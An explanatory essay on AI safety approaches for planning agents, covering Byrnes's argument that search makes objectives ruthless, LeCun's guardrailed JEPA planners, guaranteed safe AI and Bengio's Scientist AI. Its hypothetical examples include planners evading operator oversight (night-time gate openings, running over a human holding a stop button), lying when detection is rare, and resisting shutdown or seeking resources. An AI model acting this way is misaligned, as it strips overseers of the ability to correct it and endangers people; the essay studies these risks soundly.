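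Byrnes uses partly invented figures for a hard mathematical proof to illustrate how much imitation contributes to a language model. A network with random weights would produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. The probability rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining therefore doubles the probability about 156 times, and all later training doubles it about eight more times. The figures illustrate why he thinks post-training mostly favours some human patterns over others. In the reservoir system, training the predictor improves the forecasts but does not make any gate schedule more probable, so the planner has to find the schedule by itself.

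### How search changes a mild objective

An instruction that sounds harmless when given to a person, such as "It is good if the human is happy", can lead a planner to do harm. The obvious score for a planner to use is the probability that the human ends up happy. Suppose the predictor gives 0.70 for cooking her a good dinner, 0.80 for finishing her tax return and 0.99 for drugging her. The planner picks the drug. Nothing in the objective favours drugging specifically, but it also leaves out consent and which kinds of happiness count, and the search compares every plan it can reach. Byrnes calls algorithms of this type "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn a mild preference into an instruction to maximise something by any available means.

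A rule against lying changes in a similar way. Suppose a lie gains the system 5 points, but the system loses 100 points whenever somebody catches it lying. If people catch one lie in ten, the expected loss per lie is 10 points, so honesty scores higher. If they catch one in a hundred, the expected loss is 1 point, so lying scores higher. The programmer meant to discourage lying, but search optimizes a score that penalizes only the lies people catch.

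Byrnes says that anyone who worked with planning and reinforcement learning in the 2010s will recognise this. He points to a collection of examples that DeepMind published in 2020, including a program called PlayFun that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. These examples are good evidence that search exploits gaps in an objective, but weaker evidence for the deliberate scheming Byrnes expects from later systems, because a program like PlayFun has no model of people.

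### Agency from random weights

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how search can produce game-playing skill without human games to imitate. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to decide which lines of play to examine. AlphaZero plays games against itself, choosing each move by search, then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the final result. As the network improves, so does the search, which then provides better moves to train on.

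The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, given only the rules, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program in all three. Its objective was the result of the game, and it would sacrifice any piece to improve that result.

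Marks and colleagues, who explain chat models through characters, accept this view for networks trained from random weights. They write that the agency of such networks is "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like", because there was no pretraining for a persona to come from. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. The two sides still disagree about how long characters will keep controlling language models.

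AlphaZero is narrow, however. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that one method learned all three games, but the resulting networks aren't interchangeable, so one trained on chess can't play Go well. AlphaZero also had the exact rules and could play as many games as it needed. A reservoir planner can't learn by flooding the valley over and over, so it has to rely on a predictor that is sometimes wrong. MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it, is closer to the reservoir planner. Byrnes says that the AI he worries about resembles MuZero more than it does a language model.

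### Whether there are only two sources of competence

Several readers asked Byrnes how he knew that imitation and search were the only options. He acknowledged a third, conventional programming, in which people write the rules themselves, but doubted that it could lead to superintelligence. He said that if any other approach seemed likely to do so, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no other approach could work.

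The concession matters for a reservoir because engineers could write a rule that opens the channel gate whenever the forecast at the village exceeds three metres. The system would then act competently without a planner, and its preference for sparing the village would come from the engineers. The rule would also be easy to inspect. But such rules cover only the situations their writers thought of, so developers turn to search when the situations become too varied.

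The claim that a physical predictor has nobody to imitate can also fail. The reservoir's data include years of gate positions that operators chose. If engineers trained the model to output the next gate position and connected that output to the motors, they would have an imitator in Byrnes's sense. If the past operators avoided flooding the village, the imitator would tend to avoid it too, even with no w in the system. It would have no access to the operators' reasons and might do something odd in a flood larger than any on record. Still, the argument applies cleanly only to data whose values nobody chose, such as rain, pressure and starlight.

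Some readers suggested mixtures of the two sources, such as a language model that thinks for a long time, writes down its best conclusions and then trains on them. Byrnes replied that the model would also train on its mistakes and become more confident in them, and after enough rounds it would get dumber. Something has to separate the good ideas from the bad, and he argues that any selection that works for long must depend on results, which makes it search again. Defined this broadly, search includes almost any process that learns from success, so the division into two sources comes closer to being true by definition. But it also becomes less obvious that everything on the search side is ruthless. For example, a mathematician who drops a failed proof strategy is learning from results, and Byrnes himself uses this as an example of reinforcement learning in a human brain.

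### Whether search is dangerous with two gates

Byrnes is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess and design chips. His warning is about systems that can act widely in the world, whereas a reservoir planner can only move two gates.

The small number of actions limits the damage the planner can do. It can't bribe anyone or copy itself to another computer, and the worst it can do is flood whatever lies downstream. But even a few actions can be used in unexpected ways, as the pause button in Tetris was.

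In the reservoir example with w = 4, flooding the village scores 120, flooding the crops scores 200, and the planner picks the lower score. Suppose the operator disagrees with this weighting. She notices half of all river-gate openings during the day in time to send the water down the channel instead, but only one in ten at three in the morning. The predictor has learned both rates from the gate records. A daytime opening has an expected score of 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 200 = 160, and a night-time opening has 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 200 = 128. If the storm allows either time, the planner opens the river gate at night and so avoids human oversight, even though its objective has no term for the operator.

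Shapira described an even simpler case, from a slide deck by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. A robot on a grid has to push boxes to a finish line while a human holds a remote control with a stop button. The robot learns nothing and only searches through sequences of moves. It finds that running over the human raises the expected score, because then nobody can stop it.

In both cases, the problem arises only if the system predicts what a person will do. A planner connected to a weather predictor cannot work around an operator whose behaviour the predictor does not represent. It could still harm people by accident, as the reservoir planner would harm campers it doesn't count. The danger of search therefore depends both on the number of actions available and on how much of the world, including people, the predictor covers.

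One reader of Byrnes's essay proposed building useful machines within these limits. Developers would train a good world model, discard any part that had learned to act, and plan with ordinary, well-understood algorithms. The reader argued that a model of a car and its surroundings would be extremely useful even if it stayed reliable for only 30 seconds. People could also simulate a plan in the model to check whether it would hurt anyone before carrying it out.

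Byrnes asked how the check would work. He imagined a world model with ten million unlabelled concepts and a billion connections between them, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand concept numbers. Nobody could tell from the list whether the plan would kill 200 million people, and the model would revise itself several times a second. This objection is weaker for the reservoir system because, although its internal features may be obscure, its forecasts are water levels at named gauges, which anyone can read. But reading them would not help with harms the predictor doesn't forecast.

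He also thinks developers will not stop at planners for cars and reservoirs, because an AI that could work things out for itself in unfamiliar situations would be worth far more. This prediction about what people will build could be right even if every narrow planner turned out to be safe.

### Objections from imitation

Other readers questioned whether powerful AI has to go beyond imitating humans. One argued that humans invented writing and science, so a sufficiently good imitator of humans should be able to invent such things too. It would search for solutions as people do, restrained by something like human social instincts.

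Byrnes answered that language models are much better at imitating what people know than how people come to know it. A model that read the diaries of 1,000 people studying category theory would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes. He doesn't think it would learn how to make sense of new subjects well enough to found one. His test is to seal millions of AIs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and see whether they build up new sciences, as humanity did. He believes present language models would fail. He also admitted to Shapira that, if forced to guess, he would have underestimated what language-model agents can now do, so his judgement of the limits of imitation deserves some caution.

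A second group of critics accepts that future models will keep learning from results but thinks their human-like goals could survive. One reader put the chance of this above 50%, provided that developers kept training the model's character. Byrnes replied that a model that keeps making discoveries must keep changing its weights, and that its own discoveries would eventually make up nearly all of its training data. Whatever decides which discoveries to keep would then act as an objective, and the niceness from pretraining would be diluted away. The reader answered that character training could remain a fixed share of the mix, and that people often interpret new experiences in ways that strengthen the values they already have. This seems a fair answer to the dilution claim, since developers choose the proportions.

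Byrnes is most confident about systems that start with no human-like goals to preserve. When a reader asked what would change his mind, he said he would "definitely" feel confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from random weights, and got a non-psychopathic result. He would only "probably" or "maybe" be confused if the same result came from a language model that had gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Nobody has built a system that would settle the question. AlphaZero started from random weights, but it never meets a person it could mistreat, and Byrnes says that today's reinforcement learning agents are poor at most things. The case about capable planners that act among people therefore rests on theory and small examples.

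Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, objected to *Foom & Doom 2*, arguing that human feedback, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and methods for controlling untrusted AI should carry over to systems like MuZero. Interpretability has carried over to some extent, since researchers have found cyclone features in GraphCast. Byrnes is doubtful about feedback. He says that it puts "a gentle thumb on the scale" between existing behaviours in a language model, but would have to shape the behaviour from nothing in a planner. He adds that a strong search would find actions that exploit errors in whatever judge the developers had trained.

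### The human exception

Human brains also plan and learn from reward, and most people are not ruthless. Byrnes treats this as evidence about objectives. He thinks evolution built social instincts into the brain's reward function, so that kindness feels good in itself. He guesses that the relevant part would be dozens or hundreds of lines of code, though nobody knows what those lines are. He thinks an equivalent for AI probably exists, but allows that it might work only for a creature that grows up with a human body in a human community.

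Byrnes also rejects the idea that a searching system must care only about final results. A person who wants to be a good friend cares about how she behaves along the way, and applies her full intelligence to it. He believes a superintelligent AI could also have such preferences, and that they would make it less dangerous. In the reservoir example, the objective could penalise moving a gate while the operator is away, however the flood turns out.

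His view therefore allows for a well-behaved planner, provided somebody can write the right objective. He even wants that objective to look like readable code. But he says nobody yet knows what to write, and he has made the same complaint about the cost module in Yann LeCun's proposed architecture. LeCun believes that written objectives and guardrails can make a planner behave well.

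## The view that a written objective with safety constraints is enough

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who led AI research at Meta for years, wants machines to learn from cameras and sensors and to act by planning. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning", and said that language models rely on fine-tuning.

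The design dates from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). LeCun now develops it at AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails" and lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses. Much of the data for such work has no author, such as readings from the 25,000 sensors on an Airbus A380, one of LeCun's examples.

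In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) distinguished two ways to build an agent. An agent can map a situation directly to an action, as he says language-model agents do, or it can predict the consequences of possible actions and search for ones that accomplish the task. The safety argument is that the first kind of agent is restrained by habits from training, which an unusual situation may not trigger. The second kind scores every plan against its guardrails before acting, including plans that nobody thought of during training.

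### The parts of the architecture

A perception module turns raw readings into a representation of the current state, which the world model starts from. LeCun wants both to use a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns to predict an abstract representation of the missing data instead of the data themselves, so it can follow a moving object without predicting the position of every blade of grass behind it.

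A cost module then scores the predicted states. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides this module into two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures the agent's immediate discomfort as a single number. This discomfort could come from damage to the agent or from breaking a behavioural rule. The critic is a trained network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the planner finds the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, carries out only the first step, and plans again from fresh observations.

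The critic matters because a planner can predict only a limited time ahead. A reservoir planner with a two-day forecast might finish the second day with the reservoir full, which incurs no penalty yet but would be dangerous if more rain came. A critic trained on past seasons could penalize the full reservoir. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) applies a similar idea to the distance between a predicted state and a goal. With plain distance, the search can get stuck in many places, so the method trains the representation to make distance reflect how hard the goal is to reach.

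Another module, the configurator, adjusts the other modules, including the cost module, for the task at hand. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay on the 2022 paper, the configurator is therefore the only way people could change the agent's motivations.

LeCun wrote that the design of the intrinsic cost determines the nature of the agent's behaviour. He and Byrnes therefore largely agree about where a planner's values are stored, but disagree about whether anyone knows what to write there. However, part of the scoring in LeCun's design is learned, because engineers write the intrinsic cost but the critic's estimates come from experience.

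### A planning problem with numbers

LeCun's diagrams attach guardrail costs to each predicted state and a task cost to the last one. If F is the world model, ŝₜ the predicted state at step t and aₜ the action, then ŝₜ₊₁ = F(ŝₜ, aₜ), and the planner chooses the actions that minimise

J = C(ŝ_T) + Σₜ Σₖ λₖ Gₖ(ŝₜ),

where C is the task cost, each Gₖ is a guardrail cost, and λₖ is its weight.

Suppose the reservoir must release 5 million cubic metres of water in each of two six-hour blocks, through either gate. Without any release, the predictor forecasts a river level at the village of 1.4 metres in the first block and 2.2 metres in the second. Each million cubic metres released into the river adds 0.4 metres to that block's level, and each million sent down the channel floods 20 hectares of crops. The top of the riverbank is at 3 metres.

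Let the task cost be the number of hectares flooded, and the guardrail cost be the number of metres by which the river exceeds the bank, added over both blocks. If r₁ and r₂ are the amounts released into the river, in millions of cubic metres, then

J = 20(10 − r₁ − r₂) + λ[max(0, 0.4r₁ − 1.6) + max(0, 0.4r₂ − 0.8)].

| River release in each block | Crops flooded | Metres above the bank | J at λ = 100 | J at λ = 40 |
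|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 ha | 1.6 | 160 | 64 |
| 3 and 3 | 80 ha | 0.4 | 120 | 96 |
| 4 and 2 | 80 ha | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0 and 0 | 200 ha | 0 | 200 | 200 |

At λ = 100, the best schedule releases 4 million and then 2 million into the river, which brings the water exactly to the top of the bank in both blocks. Releasing 3 million each time floods the same area of crops but also floods the village, so the planner's success depends on the predictor forecasting the river's later rise.

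At λ = 40 the planner sends all the water down the river. Each extra million cubic metres sent that way saves 20 hectares and, once the river is at the top of the bank, adds 0.4λ to the guardrail cost, so the guardrail only holds if λ is above 50. A strict limit has no such threshold, but if a storm alone lifted the river above 3 metres, no schedule would satisfy the limit and the engineers would need another rule for choosing one.

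The objective still omits the campers. If their ground floods at 2.5 metres, the schedule of 4 and 2 floods them, and its score is still 80. Sparing them would mean releasing only 2.75 and 0.75 million into the river and flooding 130 hectares of crops. The planner will choose the schedule that floods 50 fewer hectares, however good its forecast is. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against blaming an inaccurate world model when the objective omits a safety concern like this one, or crediting a complete objective when the predictions are wrong.

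### V-JEPA 2-AC

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, built a robot planner along these lines at Meta. They first trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how the representation of a scene changes when a robot arm moves.

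The second stage used less than 62 hours of recordings in which people steered a Franka robot arm by remote control. Each action is seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and the training used no labels for the task or its outcome.

The objective is a photograph. An operator supplies a picture of the finished task, such as a cup in its new place, and the encoder turns it into a representation z_g. The planner looks for actions a that minimise

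E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where s is the arm's current position, z is the representation of the current camera image, and P is the representation that the model predicts will result. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. To search, the planner draws 800 candidate actions from a bell curve, keeps those with the lowest E, fits a new bell curve to them, and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out the resulting action and the planner starts again. Each action takes 16 seconds to compute.

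Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
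| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

For the last task, the operator had to supply three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner spent a fixed number of steps on each. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

Little in this system expresses a value besides the photograph and the decision to add up differences across the whole scene. The planner limits each movement to about 13 centimetres, which works as a guardrail, but the researchers set the limit because larger movements were unusual in the training data. The planner has no guardrail cost. If somebody rested a hand on the table and the photograph showed no hand, pushing the hand out of view would count in a plan's favour because it would bring the scene closer to the goal.

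V-JEPA 2's training videos are full of people, so it is not strictly a predictor without characters. With a small added classifier, it can predict a cook's action one second ahead, and its top five predictions include the right action about 40% of the time. But none of this knowledge about people enters E. The arm's human operators presumably avoided hitting things, and an imitator like Octo could learn some of their caution. V-JEPA 2-AC used the same kind of recordings only to learn what each movement does, as Byrnes would expect of a system that observes people without imitating them.

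### Longer plans and guardrails on abstract states

When V-JEPA 2-AC is given only the final photograph, it fails every attempt at picking up and placing an object, according to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). Reaching for the cup and lifting it can at first make the scene look less like the photograph, so the planner avoids those movements. The researchers added a second world model that predicts further ahead in larger steps, and used its predictions as intermediate goals for the first model. Success rose to 70% with a cup and 60% with a box.

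This also means the planner now chooses the intermediate goals, which a person previously supplied as three pictures that anyone could inspect. The planner produces them as lists of numbers, which the researchers decode into pictures only for illustration.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by LeCun, gave each level of planning its own representation. In a simulated maze, a three-level planner succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 18% for a single-level planner. In some environments, the higher levels lost information about whatever changed quickly and unpredictably. In one test, a second object moved independently and occasionally jumped to another place. Its position became harder to recover at higher levels, but the agent's position stayed easy to recover.

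A person walking through a warehouse might disappear from the higher levels in the same way, and a guardrail cannot protect someone its level does not represent. LeCun's diagrams put guardrails at every level, which would help if the lowest level still represented the person. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss was small in the robot manipulation data they examined, so it depends on the setting. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that even a single-level encoder can omit physical variables needed for planning, though extra training on those variables reduces the problem.

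*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* describes explicit planning as a major advantage because people could check a plan for catastrophic states before the agent acts. Byrnes's doubt about whether anyone could read such a plan applies here, since LeCun prefers abstract representations. Unlike the reservoir predictor, which forecasts levels at named gauges, a JEPA forecasts vectors that somebody has to translate into distances or collisions. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) adds networks that do this translation for robots, but cautions that a favourable safety value may reflect an error in the predicted states or in the translation.

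Tests on a different kind of agent, one built on a language model, also suggest that adding a prediction step does not guarantee safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predicted consequences more influence over decisions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the agents sometimes completed fewer tasks.

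### Byrnes on the intrinsic cost

All these robot planners pursue goals that a picture can express. The 2022 paper described a much broader agent with two groups of built-in costs. The first corresponds to hunger, pain and curiosity, and the second would make the agent enjoy human company and dislike human suffering. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argued that the first group would work against human control and that nobody knows how to write the second.

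An AI's hunger might be a few lines of code that check its battery. If the AI predicts that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them into doing so or, even better for its goal, to get access to a charger without needing their permission. An AI that avoids pain has a similar reason to make sure nobody can hurt it, and a curious AI has a reason to make sure nobody can deprive it of new things to learn.

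Byrnes thinks deleting these three costs wouldn't solve the problem. The AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and almost any other strong goal, including designing a better solar cell, would also give it a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. He also doesn't think treating the AI kindly would be enough, because people who repay kindness have social motives that the AI would lack unless somebody built them in.

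The 2022 paper describes those social motives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would implement them. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy or pain. Engineers train a network to reproduce a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, until they deliriously thank it for continuing. This scene could get the highest ratings for joy, company and praise, and the lowest for pain.

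Such a cost is safe only if two learned functions work outside their training range. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the AI has tried. The AI's search makes both problems worse because it looks for whatever scores best, including plans that score well only by mistake. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own, and finds that certain odd textures produce enormous scores.

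LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. But immutability also preserves errors, and in Byrnes's example the network fooled by the textures is already immutable.

A reader objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's internal variables instead of raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the first problem, but said the raters would then have to label states they could not interpret. He also asked how a fixed cost module could still work when the representation it receives changes as the world model learns. Another reader suggested updating the world model only between versions of the AI, perhaps no more than once every five years, so that people could keep up. This would conflict with LeCun's aim of agents that adapt quickly.

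How far the critique applies depends on what the cost function has to measure. Measuring a gauge reading doesn't require a network trained on people's opinions, and a planner that controls two gates has few ways to seek power. Measuring human happiness does require something like that network, and LeCun's broader ambitions depend on having one. His 2026 lecture does not settle how far the critique applies to them. One slide shows a two-level plan for a trip from New York to Paris. The upper level's cost is the distance to Paris, and the lower level's is the distance to the airport. Both levels have boxes marked "Guardrail", but the slide doesn't specify what the guardrails forbid.

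### Replies to Byrnes

LeCun's response to such worries is to rely on safeguards and correction. A commenter on *Safety Implications*, summarising a 2019 online exchange between LeCun and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, judged that LeCun thinks in terms of safeguards that let people recover if an AI behaves badly, rather than in terms of giving it the right values. Another commenter described his approach as empirical and iterative. These are other people's readings of him, but they fit the architecture, in which engineers can keep adding guardrails.

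The approach suits the reservoir well. If the first storm shows that λ is too low or that the objective omits a campsite, the engineers can fix the mistake before the next storm. The approach suits an agent much less if a single bad plan could stop people from fixing the mistake.

LeCun also recommends that researchers abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't have the predicted result. This would not reassure Byrnes, because he thinks both planning and reinforcement learning turn mild objectives into ruthless ones.

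*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, an essay replying to Byrnes, proposes an "Altruism Controller" that would record how much social costs and selfish costs, such as those for power and resources, each contribute to a plan's score. Selfish costs might normally dominate when a robot decides how to move its arm, while social costs might dominate when it plans its day. If selfish costs unexpectedly dominated the plan for the day, the controller would make the robot reconsider at a higher level or change how it generates plans.

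The controller could catch an openly selfish plan, but it would probably miss the heroin plan because that plan scores well on the social costs. The essay offers no absolute guarantee and says the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it.

The essay also suggests giving the critic extra components that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning. It describes disagreement among humans as perhaps the biggest obstacle. Byrnes replied that he would still have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion mattered. A further proposal by the same author, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent*, responds by taking the missing judgement from a language model, which brings a character back into the system.

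### Guaranteed safe AI

If engineers can write the constraints down, they can also demand a proof that the system obeys them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, including how uncertain the description is. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. ARIA, a British research funding agency where Dalrymple worked, set out to develop this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

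Russell and his coauthors think testing alone cannot justify high confidence that an AI system is safe, because testers can miss serious failures. They compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

For the reservoir, the specification might require that the chance of the river overtopping the bank during a storm be at most 1%. Suppose the world model has an error bound under which the real level in each block has at most a 0.5% chance of being more than 0.2 metres above the forecast. A verifier can then approve any schedule that keeps both forecasts at or below 2.8 metres. The river would overtop the bank only if the real level were more than 0.2 metres above the forecast in at least one block, which has a probability of at most 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%.

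The earlier schedule of 4 and 2 fails this check because it puts the forecast exactly at 3 metres. The best schedule that passes it releases 3.5 and then 1.5 million cubic metres into the river and floods 100 hectares of crops, 20 more than before. Unlike the guardrail cost, the limit holds no matter how valuable the crops are.

The proof is about the model, so it protects the village only if the error bound holds for the real river. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. If a fallen tree can block the river below the village and the model doesn't include fallen trees, the village could flood even though the mathematics in the certificate is correct.

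Such a bound is difficult to get for a predictor trained on sensor records. An engineer could estimate it from past forecasting errors, but this assumes future storms will resemble past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise safety testing for relying on a similar assumption. A bound derived from the physics of water would be more convincing for a river, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent for a city full of people.

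The specification raises the same difficulty that Byrnes found in the intrinsic cost. One of the paper's examples is a rule that an AI must never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Verifying it would first require formal definitions of harm and causation, for which the paper cites theoretical proposals. The paper suggests using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and says society should decide which risks are acceptable. It also acknowledges that a written specification tends to leave a substantial gap between what it requires and what its writers intended. If the specification mentioned only the village, a verifier would approve the schedule of 3.5 and 1.5, although a river at 2.8 metres still floods the campers.

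Some engineers combine parts of both approaches in narrower systems. *GURU* (2026), a design for running spacecraft and nuclear reactors, treats a JEPA world model as "one carefully bounded component". It adds symbolic verification and a check that stops the system from acting when conditions differ too much from its training data. Byrnes considered a similar penalty for unfamiliar plans and thought the obvious versions would cripple an AI meant to learn new things and do research. A reservoir controller doesn't need to do either, so in a storm larger than any on record it could leave both gates to the operator.

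## The view that a predictor needs no values if it only answers questions

The reservoir system is still useful when the operator works both gates herself, because it can forecast what would happen if she moved them. Some researchers think developers should only build predictors that answer questions like this. In their view, such a predictor needs no values, and having no characters in its data is an advantage because the predictor never learns to behave like somebody who wants things.

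The main advocate of this view is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero (2025), in response to evidence of deception and self-preservation in advanced AI models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes his alternative to AI agents, a non-agentic system called Scientist AI that could help researchers and act as a check on agents. According to LawZero's *Research* page, agency depends on intelligence, goals and ways to act. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with no goals and few ways to act.

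An older and simpler proposal keeps people out of the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a model trained only on science, engineering and mathematics so that it learns as little as possible about people. A system that does not represent people cannot plan to deceive them, just as a planner cannot work around an operator whose behaviour its predictor never learned. GraphCast already nearly fits the description of STEM AI. However, STEM AI could not answer questions that depend on people, such as how many villagers would leave in time after a flood warning. In microscope AI, another of the eleven proposals, people would study a trained predictor's internals to learn what it had discovered, rather than use its answers. Hydrologists have done something similar by looking for soil moisture inside neural networks that predict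 river flow.

### Learning from text without imitating its authors

Scientist AI learns from human text because much of what is known about diseases, economies and people exists only in writing. But ordinary training on text produces characters. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model might learn from people's writing without imitating the writers.

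Before training, a program would turn every document into statements that are either true or false. It would record direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer code as facts, and almost everything else as an act of communication with a source and date. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data would record only that the society claimed this. The claim itself becomes a hypothesis, and the predictor should give it a very low probability.

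The predictor is then trained to explain these records. Whenever somebody makes a claim, the training procedure has to include its truth among the latent variables that might explain why they made it.

Suppose a council publishes a leaflet about the embankment above the village. There is a 70% chance that the embankment is sound. The council would call it safe 95% of the time if it were sound and 80% of the time if it were not, because councils like to reassure people. A model that imitates council leaflets would therefore write "safe" with probability

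0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.905.

A model that treats the leaflet as evidence would use Bayes' rule and give the embankment a probability of 0.665 / 0.905 ≈ 0.73 of being sound. Scientist AI is supposed to output 0.73 when asked whether the embankment is sound, and 0.905 only when asked what the council would write.

It is uncertain whether a model would learn this distinction for claims that nobody has measured. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the training data would be records of what people said. Bengio and colleagues assume that one underlying fact usually explains many people's statements more compactly than a separate explanation for each. They present this as an assumption to test by experiment. They also specify what the program that rewrites the documents must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm. The predictor would not start from an existing language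 model, so its developers couldn't use the easiest source of general knowledge.

Physical records need much less of this treatment. A record such as "The village gauge read 2.4 metres at 06:00" already identifies its source, and a gauge has no way of speaking for a model to imitate. The predictor still has to allow for the possibility that the gauge is faulty, much as it allows for the possibility that a council is overconfident.

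### Estimating harm before answering

An honest answer can still cause harm, for example by helping somebody build a weapon. Scientist AI therefore includes a check on its own answers. People define a harmful event H in ordinary language, such as "more than ten people drown". The predictor then estimates the probability of H both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it.

The system compares these estimates as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% count for much more than a rise from 50.1% to 50.5%. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a chosen amount α. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% increases the log-odds by about 1.6, from −6.91 to −5.29, so with α = 1 the system would withhold the answer.

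The preference against drowning is therefore in H, α and the code that applies them. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to people. They say a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They argue that their guardrail can use a less robust one, because nothing else uses it and nothing trains the predictor to get around it.

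Training must also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, a condition called consequence invariance. Developers may train it to predict the effects of an answer, but they may not prefer one version of the predictor because its answers had better effects. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a public summary of the work, treats this rule as central to the safety case. However, the rule applies to training, and a predictor might still acquire something like an aim in several ways.

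### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines performative prediction as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality, including the outcome being predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says this is common and occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. For example, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that price predictions from Zillow, a property company, affect what houses sell for. GraphCast's forecasts do not affect a storm over the ocean, but a forecast does affect the river below the reservoir if the operator acts on it.

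Suppose the predictor publishes a forecast each June of how full a reservoir will be in August. If the forecast is below 50%, farmers worry about a shortage and fill their private tanks early, which leaves the reservoir 30% full in August. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they take only what they need, and the reservoir is 80% full. Forecasts of 30% and 80% are therefore both self-consistent, meaning that either will come true if the predictor publishes it.

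In other cases, publishing a forecast makes it wrong. If the operator does nothing during a storm, the river will reach 3.4 metres at the village, and if she opens the channel gate, it will reach 2.6 metres. She opens the gate if the forecast is above 3 metres and otherwise leaves it closed. Any forecast above 3 metres then leads to a level of 2.6, and any other forecast leads to 3.4, so no published forecast can be right.

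*Performative Prediction* (2023) reports that the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed this problem invalidated economic forecasts in general. Three later scholars replied that a self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. In the storm, the operator could open the gate a little wider for each extra centimetre in the forecast, so that f(q) = 6 − q for forecasts between 2.6 and 3.4 metres. A forecast of 3 metres would then come true.

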